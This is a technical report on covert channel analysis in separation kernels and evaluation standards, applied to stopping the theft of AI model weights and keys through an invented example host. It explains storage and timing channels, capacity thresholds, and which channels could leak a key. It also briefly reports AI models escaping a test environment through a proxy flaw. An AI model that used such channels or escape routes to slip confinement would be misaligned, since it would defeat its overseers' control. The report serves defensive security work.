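# Covert channel analysis in separation kernels and what it says about stealing model weights

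## What a covert channel is and why separation kernels are searched for them

A separation kernel is a small operating system core that divides a computer into isolated compartments, called partitions, each with its own memory, processor time and devices. It permits only the flows of information between partitions that its configuration lists. A covert channel is a path by which a program sends information in violation of such a policy, using something not meant for communication. Covert channel analysis involves finding these paths, estimating how many bits per second each can carry, and recording what the builders did about each one. It was developed for military computers that held secrets of several classifications at once. This report applies it to newer secrets, the weights of large AI models and the much smaller keys and add-on files stored with them. Weights are the billions of numbers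 that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run a copy of the model. They can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The argument that a slow channel can do little harm because the secret is so large, known as the bandwidth argument, holds for only some of the secrets on a machine.

Suppose two partitions, A and B, are not permitted to communicate, so neither can read the other's memory or send it a message. The kernel, however, keeps a single fixed-size table of running processes for the whole machine. A program in A can fill rows by starting processes and free them by ending processes. When a program in B tries to start a process, it succeeds if a row is free and gets an error if none is. The result gives B one bit of information about what A did, and enough repetitions make a message. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) lists this case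 as table-space exhaustion.

The program in A is the sender, which can read the secret. The program in B is the receiver, which can pass the secret on, for instance to a network. The two cooperate, and somebody has arranged beforehand what a full table will mean.

The process table makes a storage channel, in which the sender changes a stored value or resource state that the receiver can observe. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver measures it. Two partitions that take turns on one processor can have a timing channel, because the receiver can measure how long it waited. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction, defining a *covert storage channel* in terms of a storage location and a *covert timing channel* in terms of response time. Gligor adds that a stored value can remain until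 the receiver reads it, whereas the receiver must detect a timing signal immediately or lose it.

The distinction between storage and timing channels is not very firm in theory. Gligor sees no fundamental difference and keeps the two names for consistency with the US evaluation criteria. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalls that one researcher described a channel through the movement of a disk arm as a timing channel with a storage exploitation, or possibly the reverse. The distinction is useful mainly because different defences work against the two kinds. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) reports that storage channels can in principle be eliminated completely, and that this has been proved for seL4, a small kernel with machine-checked proofs of its behaviour. That proof covers only the machine state that the kernel touches. *Taming AI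 Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) still lists timing channels as outside seL4's proofs, which also assume that the hardware is correct.

### Confinement and separation

Lampson (1973) described the problem before separation kernels existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* imagines a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's service program and wants to be certain that it cannot pass the data to its owner. The service could, for example, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, encode it in the bill it sends, or open and close files so that another program sees them as locked or free. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, which a program running alongside can detect as a change in speed. Lampson sorted these into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, a name he kept for things "not intended for information transfer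 at all", such as system load. (Current usage is wider and counts storage channels as covert.) Forbidding a program to call any other program would certainly confine it, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. Since even an innocuous request to the operating system can leak data, the system itself must be trustworthy. Its builders have to enumerate every channel and block it, although he doubted that any rigorous way existed to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking may also mean slowing programs down or generating useless disk activity, so for customers willing to accept some leakage, he suggested limiting the capacity of the channels instead.

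Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) proposed the separation kernel as an alternative to the security kernels of the time. Those kernels imposed one policy on the whole machine and then needed exceptions for ordinary jobs like printing, and the exceptions were hard to verify. Rushby suggested that designers first imagine each component in its own box, with a few wires between the boxes, and then build a kernel that recreates this arrangement on one processor so faithfully that no component can tell the difference. The kernel he described ran on a PDP-11 minicomputer and took up about 5,000 words of memory. His example is a network encryption device in which a "red" part handles readable data and a "black" part faces the network. Encrypted data passes between them through a cryptographic unit, and packet headers go around it through a bypass with a simple checking program,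 the censor. Red and black have to communicate, but only by these two routes. To check that there are no others, Rushby would cut the permitted wires on paper, by giving each end its own copy of whatever object the two ends shared, and then prove that the parts had become completely isolated. The bypass remained a weak point because he required the censor only to reduce illicit communication to an acceptable level.

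A covert channel therefore means that a separation kernel has failed at its only job. *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile*, by Nguyen, Levin and Irvine, defines that job as ensuring that nothing a program does in one partition can be detected in another, unless the kernel has explicitly set up a means. The full process table breaks that rule even though no data crosses in the ordinary sense. From the 1980s, US evaluation criteria required a search for such channels in high-assurance systems. The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide, written mainly by Gligor, calls for identifying the channels, determining the highest rate each can reach, handling them under a defined policy, and producing evidence that the handling follows the policy.

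### Why access control does not stop these channels

An access check determines only whether a program may perform a given operation on a given object. In the process table example, every check passes, because the program in A may start and end its own processes and the program in B may ask for a new one. The program in A sends information by controlling whether B's permitted request succeeds. NIST's *covert channel* entry defines such a channel as one that lets two cooperating entities violate the policy without exceeding their access authorizations. Rushby had earlier made a related complaint that kernels that merely check access protect the physical representation of information but don't stop the information itself from leaking.

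Millen had just finished a mathematical proof that an experimental kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard set of rules about which programs may read and write data at which classification. In a meeting, the kernel's designer then explained how a highly classified process could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but it didn't rule out this channel because the model didn't include disk quotas.

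Gligor argues that covert channels are irrelevant where programs can grant access at their own discretion, since a malicious program can share the file directly. Covert channel analysis makes sense only where programs can't override the rules, as is the case with a separation kernel's configuration. What counts as covert depends on which flows that configuration permits. A path from A to B may be a violation under one configuration and authorized under another, so an analyst needs the configuration as well as the kernel's code.

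### Covert channels, side channels and capacity

Unlike a covert channel, a side channel has no willing sender. A victim, such as an encryption routine, leaks information through its normal operation to an attacker who watches from outside. Ge and colleagues reject the traditional view that covert channels are the lesser threat because they need help from inside. Their counterexample is Spectre, an attack in which the processor speculatively runs fragments of code that leak data through a covert channel. The inside help came from legitimate code that the attacker had induced to misbehave.

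Evaluators gain more from measuring a covert channel than a side channel, because a cooperating sender can use the hardware far more efficiently than a victim does by accident. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) states that the capacity of a covert channel is therefore an upper limit on the side channel that uses the same mechanism. Closing the covert channel also closes the side channel, but the reverse does not hold. For example, Ge and colleagues knew of no side-channel attack that relied only on the bandwidth of a shared memory bus, although covert channels through the bus were well established.

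Capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry information reliably. Other programs also start and end processes, so B will sometimes find the table full for reasons unrelated to A. The sender can compensate for this noise with repetition or an error-correcting code. The extra bits slow the message, but the noise does not necessarily close the channel. Lampson had already observed that a suitable encoding gets information through however small the sender's effect on the system, as long as it is not zero. Older documents use "bandwidth" to mean capacity, which Gligor concedes is an abuse of a term from analog communication.

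The hardware that runs AI models also has such channels. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a processor to a graphics chip and can split the chip into instances for tenants who do not trust each other. They measured a covert channel between two instances at about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% of the bits wrong, and at 15,500 with roughly 5% wrong. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It described the side-channel leakage as coarse-grained and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the chip's fast interconnect. The researchers answer that their attack does not need a shared link. NVIDIA's first point also largely does not apply to covert channels, because a cooperating sender and receiver do not depend on what a victim happens to reveal. The GH200's instances are not partitions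 of a separation kernel, but a kernel on that hardware would have the same problem unless it could control the shared parts.

### The attacker

The threat model assumes a strong attacker who already has code running inside the partition that holds the secret. That code may have arrived through a planted flaw, a compromised library, or an exploit against software that was not malicious when installed. The attacker also controls, or can read from, a receiver in a partition that can send data outside the system. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) uses almost the same arrangement, with an untrusted program that possesses the secret and an unconfined domain that contains the spy. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) likewise treats insider help as the worst case of leakage. A defence that stops deliberate leaks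 through a given mechanism also stops accidental leaks through it.

Gligor thought this assumption fair in general, because most applications on a secure system are untrusted code and nobody can verify them all. His reasoning applies fairly strongly to machine learning software, which uses many outside libraries, two of which were compromised in autumn 2026. On 21 October a tampered release of LiteLLM, a widely used library that connects software to AI models, appeared on PyPI, the public index from which Python programs install their libraries. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub access tokens and also reached the library's Docker images. According to *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026), which summarizes the maintainers' report, they pointed the official release pipeline at a lookalike repository,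 and the pipeline built, signed and published the result. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that the release stole credentials and loaded code remotely. It ran every time Python started, so it affected even programs that never used the library (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November attackers took over that package and pushed two malicious versions in roughly half an hour.

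These cases show that foreign code can get in under a valid signature. They are weaker evidence of how often it would reach a well-run model server. The LiteLLM release was live for about two hours by the maintainers' account, so an operator who waits a day before installing updates would not have installed it. The other way in is through an exploit. Alhindi cites an escape in July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of their test environment through a flaw in the package proxy that was the environment's only exit. He argues more broadly that the code that usually confines an AI system is too large to verify, since it includes an operating system kernel, a container runtime and several proxies, while seL4 has about 10,000 lines.

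It is harder to say whether an attacker who got in would use a covert channel. According to Millen, the hidden program must find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period without tripping an alarm, while a receiver runs at the same time. Millen reports that when Bob Morris was asked at a workshop whether any malicious party had actually tried this, his whole answer was "Yes." That is thin evidence, since it came with no example. But a separation kernel limits the attacker's other options. Malware like the LiteLLM release needs a way to send out what it steals, and inside a partition with no network connection it would have to misuse a permitted flow or find a covert one.

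### The example host

The worked examples all use one invented machine, the example host, which has three partitions under a separation kernel. The model partition runs a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each for a total of 500 GB. The network partition connects to the outside world, and the key partition holds encryption keys. The configuration allows two flows. The first carries prompts and answers between the network partition and the model partition. Through the second, the model partition sends requests to the key partition to decrypt stored weights. The second flow never carries the key itself, and no flow connects the key partition to the network partition. The kernel and the hardware beneath it belong to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold.

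A thief might want any of three things from this machine.

| Secret | Where it sits | Size | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk weights | Model partition | 500 GB | 4 trillion |
| Adapter | Model partition | 20 MB | 160 million |
| Encryption key | Key partition | 32 bytes | 256 |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a large model and can be stored separately. The bulk weights are 25,000 times the size of the adapter, which is 625,000 times the size of the key. The assumption about the attacker is also less likely to hold at the bottom of the table than at the top, because the key partition can run a short program with few libraries, while the model partition runs the whole machine learning stack.

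The answers that leave through the network partition could carry stolen bits hidden in the choice of words. Lampson called this kind of path a legitimate channel, and his example was a bill with a message hidden in it. Millen classes it as information hiding. Covert channel analysis looks only for unlisted flows, so it will not find this listed one, and the operator needs other controls, such as a cap on how much data may leave. On unlisted flows, the size of the secret matters a great deal. Millen guessed that a reader's most valuable information was probably an encryption key, which was 512 bits long in his example.

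## What the evaluation standards require

Since 1983, the strictest US criteria for secure computers have required developers to search for covert channels and evaluators to check the result. The oldest criteria also suggested a maximum tolerable speed for a channel. Their successor for separation kernels let the vendor set that limit, and the vendor of one kernel that passed evaluation twice did not publish one. The standards therefore give an operator protecting model weights detailed rules for the analysis but little help in deciding what result is good enough.

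### The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria

The US National Computer Security Center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, often called the Orange Book, in August 1983. The Department of Defense made it a departmental standard in December 1985 after a few changes, as Gligor recounts. The book sorts systems into four divisions, from D (lowest) to A (highest), and subdivides some of them into numbered classes.

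Covert channel analysis begins at class B2. The developer must search thoroughly for storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. Class B3 extends the search to timing channels, and class A1 also requires the analysis to use formal methods, meaning mathematical specifications of the system. The developer must also document the results and the trade-offs of restricting the channels. If the audit log cannot detect the use of a known storage channel, the documentation must give that channel's bandwidth.

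How fast is too fast is the subject of a separate guideline in the Orange Book, which contains three figures.

| Capacity of the channel | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | High; a system holding several classifications should not contain it |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Over 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to audit its use, wherever possible |

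The figure of 100 bits per second is about the rate at which many older computer terminals ran. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device displayed it. The threshold of 1 bit per second was set because every such system has some slow channels built deep into its design, and slowing them further can degrade performance for legitimate users. Auditing burdens the system less, so the guideline sets a lower threshold for it, at one bit in ten seconds. Between 1 and 100 bits per second, the guideline accepts that removing every channel may be impractical and relies on auditing to detect a serious leak.

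None of these figures is an estimate of harm, and Gligor concedes that they rest on no specific policy. They are also only guidelines, so a developer could exceed them without breaking a requirement. Their main weakness here is that they don't depend on the size of the secret. On the example host, a channel of 0.1 bits per second would be slow enough to escape auditing but would leak the 256-bit encryption key in about 43 minutes.

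The 1993 guide, which advises vendors on these requirements without adding to them, excludes channels that only administrators could exploit through privileged software, because administrators have easier ways to leak secrets. An analysis that follows the guide therefore gives no protection against a dishonest administrator of the model server. The guide does include channels that carry information inwards. In Gligor's example, a user who isn't trusted to handle payments sends instructions through a covert channel to hostile code hidden in an accounts program, and the program prints cheques it should not. On the example host, an unlisted path from the network partition into the key partition would matter for the same reason, even if no information could come back along it.

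### The Separation Kernel Protection Profile

The Common Criteria, an international catalogue of security requirements, later replaced the Orange Book. A protection profile selects requirements from the catalogue for one class of product and leaves some blanks, which each vendor fills in when writing a security target for its own product. The *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), from the Information Assurance Directorate of the National Security Agency (NSA), selected requirements for separation kernels from version 2.3 of the catalogue. "High robustness" refers to settings with very sensitive information and highly capable attackers.

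The profile treats the exploitation of covert channels as a separate threat and provides two defences. The NSA checks the vendor's analysis of the kernel, and whoever deploys the kernel runs only applications they can trust not to use the remaining channels.

The requirement for the analysis has the code AVA_CCA_EXP.2. AVA is the catalogue's class for vulnerability assessment, CCA stands for covert channel analysis, and EXP marks a requirement worded for the profile instead of copied from the catalogue. In the table, D marks a developer's duty, C the content of the documentation and E an evaluator's duty.

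| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2.1D | Search for covert channels between partitions, judged against the flow policy |
| 2.2D | Provide documentation of the analysis |
| 2.1C | Identify the channels and estimate their capacity |
| 2.2C | Describe the search procedures and the information they need |
| 2.3C | Describe all assumptions made |
| 2.4C | Describe how the capacity estimates were made, based on worst cases |
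| 2.5C | Describe the worst-case exploitation scenario for each channel |
| 2.6C | Give evidence that the search method is systematic |
| 2.1E | Confirm that the documentation meets these requirements |
| 2.2E | Confirm that the results show the product meets its functional requirements |
| 2.3E | Validate the analysis selectively through testing |

The search covers only channels between partitions, even though a kernel may also enforce finer rules about which program can use which resource. The Information Assurance Directorate reasons that everything inside one partition belongs to the same class of information, so a leak within the partition does not cross a boundary that matters. On the example host, the adapter and the bulk weights share the model partition, so an analysis that met every clause in the table would still not cover a leak of the adapter from one program in that partition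 to another. To protect the adapter from the rest of the machine learning software, the operator would need to give the adapter its own partition.

A search is systematic if it is structured and repeatable, so that somebody else can validate it. The profile does not prescribe a method, and a systematic search can still miss channels. The profile did not adopt exhaustive analysis, a stricter grade in version 2.3 of the Common Criteria.

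Because the standards emphasize worst cases, an analyst estimating capacity in the process table example should assume that no other program is filling or freeing rows. Other activity would slow the sender down, so a rate measured on a busy machine would understate the channel's capacity. The required scenario should show what the sender and receiver need to reach the estimated rate, so that an operator can check whether the programs on the actual machine have it.

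Clause 2.3C, a single line on assumptions, is important because a vendor can honestly arrive at a very low capacity estimate by assuming a favourable configuration, such as one with part of the hardware switched off. The estimate is correct for that configuration but may be badly wrong for the one a customer runs. Readers of a channel analysis would do well to start with its assumptions.

A different requirement, FDP_IFF.3, obliges the kernel to limit the capacity of storage and timing channels between partitions. The profile leaves the limit blank, and the vendor must fill in a "metric establishing maximum covert channel capacity". No accompanying note suggests a value, and the clause does not repeat the Orange Book's thresholds. According to the profile's rationale, the bound applies to any *identified* channel, so it does not cover a channel that the search missed.

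There is a reasonable case for leaving the value blank, since the same kernel might separate flight controls in one installation and encryption keys in another, and experience with the Orange Book suggests that a universal figure would have been arbitrary. But the blank also weakens the evaluation. Clause 2.2E requires the evaluator to confirm that the results of the analysis show that the product meets its functional requirements. If the security target contains only a description instead of a number, the evaluator has no clear pass mark for the estimated capacities.

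### Why the applications must be trustworthy

The profile's second defence rests on an assumption called A.COVERT_CHANNELS. The assumption is that, if the kernel has covert channels, there is enough confidence in every program running on it to outweigh the risk that the program will use them. The confidence required depends on the assets the program can reach.

According to the Information Assurance Directorate's rationale, the profile allows storage and timing channels to remain in the kernel, and any application could use them to violate the security policy. If the owner of the information cannot tolerate that risk, the applications themselves need sufficient assurance, through a Common Criteria evaluation or some other means. In the profile's threat environment, they need the same assurance as the kernel, which the rationale gives as "EAL6+". Common Criteria assurance levels run from EAL1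 to EAL7, and the plus sign means that the product meets some requirements beyond its level.

The label is somewhat loose because the profile makes no formal claim to any level, so its requirements give a better idea of the standard. A kernel's developer must write a formal model of the security policy and prove that it corresponds to a formal presentation of the functional specification. The detailed design must describe the algorithm in each module, and the developer must justify any unused or redundant code. Tests must cover every external interface. The NSA then carries out its own penetration tests, acting as a highly skilled and well-resourced attacker.

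A machine learning stack does not meet this standard. The model partition runs a model server, numerical libraries, accelerator drivers and many outside packages, which change frequently. Nobody has a formal specification of the whole, let alone a proof that the code matches one. The compromised LiteLLM release, which brought the attackers' code to users as a routine update, shows how far ordinary practice is from this level. The model's behaviour comes from training, so an evaluator has no detailed design against which to check its 500 billion parameters. The phrase "some other means" leaves room for alternatives to a formal evaluation, and an operator can review code and delay updates. Those measures reduce the risk, but they don't provide assurance comparable to the kernel's.

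The assumption also fits poorly with the older idea of what a secure operating system is for. Gligor calls the ability to run untrusted applications without undue loss of security a major tenet of trusted systems, and he thought it impractical to bring every application that might hide hostile code into the trusted computing base. Where the remaining channels are too dangerous to tolerate, A.COVERT_CHANNELS requires nearly as much of applications as if they were in that base, though it does not formally put them there. To protect the weights, the operator has to reject the assumption and expect that software in the model partition will try to leak them. The kernel and the hardware alone must then keep the channels slow enough.

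The assumption is more plausible for the encryption key. It concerns the assets each program can reach, and on the example host only the program in the key partition can reach the key. That program can be short, so an expensive evaluation is at least conceivable. Even a successful evaluation would mainly show that the program isn't designed to send the key out. Such a program can still leak the key through a side channel, which the operator would have to examine separately.

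A related assumption, A.TRUSTED_FLOWS, covers the flows that the configuration does list. The operator must order the partitions' information so that permitted flows normally run in one direction, for instance from less sensitive to more sensitive. Any program allowed to send information against that order needs assurance that matches the value of everything it can access. On the example host, prompts flow from the network partition to the more sensitive model partition, and answers flow back against the order. The same machine learning stack sends the answers, so it fails this requirement too.

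The operator could put a small checking program between the two partitions, much as Rushby's design put a censor on the bypass, and have evaluators examine it closely. This would make the check on the return flow more trustworthy, but it would not establish what information the answers contain. The Information Assurance Directorate warns that once the rules allow a flow between partitions, working out which information will cross is generally intractable.

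### How INTEGRITY-178B filled in the blank

INTEGRITY-178B is a real-time operating system from the American company Green Hills Software. Two evaluations against the profile led to validation reports in 2008 and 2011. Each evaluation covered a specific version of the kernel on a single circuit board with a PowerPC 750CXe processor.

In the security target for the earlier evaluation, Green Hills Software (2008) filled the FDP_IFF.3 blank with a description instead of a figure in bits per second. The entry limits covert channels to a maximum that depends on how the "System Architect", the administrator who writes the configuration, sets scheduling and caching and controls jitter and exceptions. Green Hills Software's *Security Target* (2010), for a later version of the kernel, uses the same wording.

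The settings named in the entry do matter, because the configuration can either give each partition fixed windows of processor time or let a group of partitions share a block of time, in which case one may affect how long another waits. Jitter is a delay at the boundary between windows. If a program calls the kernel just before its window ends, the next partition may start late, by an amount that depends on the call and its timing. A sender could choose whether to cause the delay, and a receiver in the next partition could measure it. Because the capacity of such a channel varies with the schedule, the vendor could not have given one exact figure for every customer, but it could have published a formula or a worst case for a stated configuration.

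For storage channels, Green Hills Software makes the stronger claim that none can exist between partitions. It argues that partitions can share only resources that the configuration defines in advance and explicitly authorizes for sharing. Programs can create some objects while running, but cannot share them with another partition, and their own partition's memory allotment limits how many they can create. This answers the process table example fairly well, because a program that creates too many objects exhausts only its own partition's allowance. In the 2010 version, programs could also create tasks while running, and Green Hills Software extended the same argument to those tasks.

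The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but the security target only summarizes it. A reader would also want to know that no kernel variable outside the objects visible to programs reveals one partition's activity to another. Green Hills and the aerospace company Rockwell Collins produced a formal model of the kernel's security policy. But as Millen's story of the disk quota shows, a proof about a model covers only the resources the model includes, and an outsider cannot check them all from the public documents.

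The audit log offers limited help. The profile requires the kernel to be able to record the use of identified covert channels. To meet this requirement, Green Hills Software lists failed message transfers and a startup record showing whether the partition scheduler is off. Running without that scheduler would open certain timing channels, so the startup record reveals a dangerous configuration, but it would not show that somebody was sending a secret through a channel. Auditing is off by default, and once the architect enables it, a full log overwrites its oldest records unless a program has already read them.

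The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees Common Criteria evaluations in the United States, accepted the product. The commercial laboratory that evaluated it, run by Science Applications International Corporation, had also prepared the 2008 security target for Green Hills, so the NSA's own work is the more independent evidence. However, NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) describes only the NSA's penetration testing. It does not report which covert channels, if any, the NSA tested under clause 2.3E or what rates the NSA found.

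The validators' comments are the most informative public statement about the channels. The validators write that the kernel can eliminate most covert channels and reduce the capacity of the rest "to below any desired bandwidth", with some loss of performance. But the administrator's guide gives only a high-level overview of how the settings affect capacity and doesn't cover the mathematical relationship, so a customer who needs a numerical limit will have to do further covert channel analysis.

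Green Hills had already done much of that work. Its security target describes a systematic search, with a capacity estimate and a worst-case scenario for each channel found. According to NIAP, the resulting report contains most of what a customer would need to configure the kernel for a particular limit, but customers do not normally receive it. The company confirmed that it would support a more detailed analysis under contract. Green Hills does not publish these figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether bringing the timing channels below 1 bit per second would sacrifice a small part of the machine's performance or most of it.

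NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) repeats these comments and adds that the evaluated configuration left the processor's L2 cache off, partly to prevent its use as a covert channel. This cache holds recently used data so that the processor does not have to fetch it from slower main memory. The evaluators neither considered nor tested the kernel with the cache on. The validators presumed that some users would turn it on for speed and warned that this might have serious consequences for security.

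This limitation alone would prevent an operator from applying the result to a model server, which could hardly run without its caches. Devices are another obstacle, because the evaluated kernel came without device drivers and its board needed only power from the PCI bus, the shared connection it plugged into. According to the 2011 report, a customer may have to trust other devices on that bus. A model server depends on accelerators that exchange large amounts of data with the rest of the machine, and the GH200 measurements show that such hardware can contain fast channels of its own. Even a kernel with a clean evaluation would need a new analysis on that hardware.

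### The present position

The NSA retired the separation kernel profile in 2011 and stopped certifying kernels against it. It explained that conformance alone did not give enough confidence that a larger system built around the kernel would protect national security information. The INTEGRITY-178B reports support this point for covert channels, because so much depended on settings the customer would choose later.

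The Common Criteria had also changed by then. In version 2.3, covert channel analysis was a separate family of requirements and became compulsory at EAL5. Version 3.1 dropped the family and left the subject to general vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN). The developer no longer has to submit a documented channel analysis by default. Instead, the evaluator looks for weaknesses of all kinds, so covert channels get only part of the evaluator's attention. The current edition, CC:2022, keeps this arrangement. Both versions retain FDP_IFF.3 and stricter requirements for removing some or all illicit flows, but these apply only if a profile or security target includes them.

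In Europe, the EURO-MILS and certMILS projects developed protection profiles for separation kernels. MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security) is an approach that builds secure systems from small, separated components. Both projects used version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, whose catalogue has no ready-made counterpart to AVA_CCA_EXP.2. A certificate under one of their profiles therefore does not by itself show that the developer estimated the capacity of each channel. A buyer should check whether the product's security target includes FDP_IFF.3 and, if it does, read what the vendor wrote in the blank.

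An operator can still use the retired profile as a private specification. Its clauses on worst cases, assumptions and exploitation scenarios are a sound list of what a channel analysis should contain, and a contract can require the vendor to provide the full report. The operator would need to fill the blank in FDP_IFF.3 with a number and name the hardware and settings it applies to. For the model partition, the contract should also remove A.COVERT_CHANNELS, so that the vendor must analyse the kernel with a hostile sender in place.

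## Find the channels: shared resource matrices, flow analysis and proofs

The separation kernel profile requires a systematic search for covert channels but leaves the method to the vendor. Analysts have mostly used flow analysis, which traces information through program text; the shared resource matrix, which tabulates what programs share; and proofs of noninterference, which show that one program cannot affect what another observes. All three are ways to look for what Gligor describes as a covert channel: a variable inside the trusted computing base, together with operations that change it and operations that reveal its value in a way that gets around the policy. In the process table example, the variable is the number of free rows, and starting a process both changes it and tests it.

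A search for covert channels can find only what its source material describes. Gligor compares two analyses of three file-system variables in Xenix, a version of Unix, one based on the reference manuals and the other on an automated reading of the source code. The analysis from the manuals missed about half of the relevant kernel calls for one variable and a third for another. Formal specifications contain more detail than manuals, and they are available early enough for designers to remove the channels they find. But on SCOMP, a secure computer from Honeywell, much of the code had no counterpart in the specification, including code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging. Such code can hold variables that work as channels. Source code is the most complete of these materials, but it leaves out the hardware and is slow to analyze by hand. One manual analysis of Secure Xenix took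 two programmer-years.

### Syntactic flow analysis

In syntactic flow analysis, a tool traces how information moves in each statement of a program or specification. The assignment `a := b` moves information from b to a. The statement `if v = k then w := b else w := c` also moves information from v to w, even though it never copies v, because anyone who sees w may learn whether v equals k. The tool labels each variable with its place in the policy, which on a separation kernel would be a partition, and turns each flow into a formula. For `a := b`, the formula states that the configuration permits information to pass from b's partition to a's. A theorem prover tries to prove each formula, and a person has to examine any it cannot prove.

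Most of the unproved formulas can be false alarms. The SCOMP analysis left 68 formulas unproved, and only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line specification, and all but one were false alarms.

One cause is that the kernel's internal variables do not belong to any single partition, so no fixed label fits them. Gligor's example is a call in Secure Xenix that gives a program access to a message queue. The call's result depends on a kernel variable that describes the queue. The proper label for that variable changes with the calling program, so the tool cannot prove that the flow from the variable to the result is legal. The code first checks whether the caller may use the queue, and the flow occurs only if the check succeeds, but the tool analyzes only the form of the statements and does not account for what the check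 guarantees.

A false alarm is safer than a missed channel, but each false alarm takes up a skilled person's time, and a reviewer who has dismissed fifty may dismiss a real channel too. A later tool avoided this problem on Secure Xenix by taking the code's access checks into account, which left a much shorter list of flows. People still had to decide which of those flows a program could exploit.

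### The shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer published the shared resource matrix method in 1983. The analyst lists every attribute of a shared resource and every operation that programs can perform, then marks which operations read or modify which attributes. The method needs no labels on variables and works on English descriptions as well as specifications and code.

Suppose the kernel on the example host offers the operations below. The design is deliberately poor. A good separation kernel would give each partition its own object table.

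- *Create or delete object* takes or frees a slot in a table that all partitions share. Creation fails if no slot is free. The call also turns a low-space flag on or off, depending on how many slots remain.
- *Get status* returns the low-space flag. Only the network partition may call it, so that monitoring software can check the machine's health.
- *Send or receive* uses the message buffers of the two permitted flows.
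- *Queue disk request* adds a request to a queue that the model and key partitions share, and fails if the queue is full.
- *End turn* gives up the rest of a partition's processor time. The program can measure how long it waits for its next turn.
- *Access memory* is an ordinary processor instruction and not a kernel call. It changes what the processor's cache holds, and it runs faster if the cache already holds the data.

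In the matrix, R means that the operation reveals something about the attribute and M means that it modifies the attribute.

| Shared attribute | Create or delete object | Get status | Send or receive | Queue disk request | End turn | Access memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who may use it* | *All* | *Network* | *As configured* | *Model, key* | *All* | *All* |
| Free table slots | R, M | (R) | | | | |
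| Low-space flag | M | R | | | | |
| Message buffers | | | R, M | | | |
| Disk queue length | | | | R, M | | |
| Processor time | | | | | R, M | |
| Cache contents | | | | | | R, M |

The entry in brackets is an indirect flow, which the analyst adds after filling in the direct ones. *Get status* doesn't read the object table, but it does read the low-space flag. *Create or delete object* sets that flag according to the number of free slots, so a program that reads the flag learns something about the slots. In general, if an operation reads attribute x, and any operation changes x based on attribute y, then the first operation also reads y. The analyst applies this rule until it produces no new entries. The flag is a monitoring feature, the sort of code that had no specification on SCOMP, so an analyst working only from a specification might have left out the whole row.

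Any row that contains both an R and an M deserves examination. Kemmerer's conditions determine whether it can support a channel.

| | Storage channel | Timing channel |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attribute | Sender and receiver both have access to the same attribute | The same |
| Sender | Can make the attribute change | Can change how long the receiver takes to detect a change in the attribute |
| Receiver | Can detect the change | Has a time reference, such as a clock |
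| Coordination | Something starts both programs and keeps their actions in the right order | The same |

A timing channel needs a clock because the sender affects only how long the receiver's operations take. For example, reading a memory location returns the same value whether or not the data was in the cache, so the receiver has to measure the delay. Removing the call that reads the clock is a weak defence because any event that occurs at a steady rate can replace it. Gligor recommends that the analysis include every independent source of timing, such as the processors that handle input and output. On the example host, an outside accomplice could provide a clock by sending packets to the network partition at regular intervals.

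### Potential and real channels

The analyst next considers each pair of sender and receiver and gives each suspect one of Kemmerer's four labels. L means that a legal channel already exists between the two programs, N that the receiver can learn nothing useful, S that sender and receiver are the same program, and P that the suspect is a potential channel. The analyst confirms a potential channel by finding a sequence of operations that would carry a signal on the running system.

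Some potential channels have no such sequence. The Unix calls for reading and writing a file, for example, share one internal function. Analysis of that function finds flows that occur only during writing, so a program that calls *read* can never trigger them. Other cases depend on the state of the system. The Unix call *creat* reduces the number of free file records only if the file does not exist yet, so a scenario in which the file already exists would not work.

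The example host's suspects sort as follows.

| Attribute | Sender and receiver | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message buffers | Model to network | Permitted flow | The configuration lists it |
| Disk queue length | Key to model | Permitted flow | The key partition already sends decrypted weights to the model partition |
| Free table slots | Key to network | Real storage channel | One partition can fill the table and the other gets an error |
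| Low-space flag | Key to network | Real storage channel | One partition can push the table past the threshold and the other reads the flag |
| Processor time | Key to network | Potential channel only | Each partition has fixed windows, so a turn that ends early does not bring the next one forward |
| Cache contents | Key to network | Real timing channel | Both partitions use the same cache, and the receiver can time its own memory accesses |

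The table slots also work in the opposite direction, from the network partition into the key partition, because both can make the same call.

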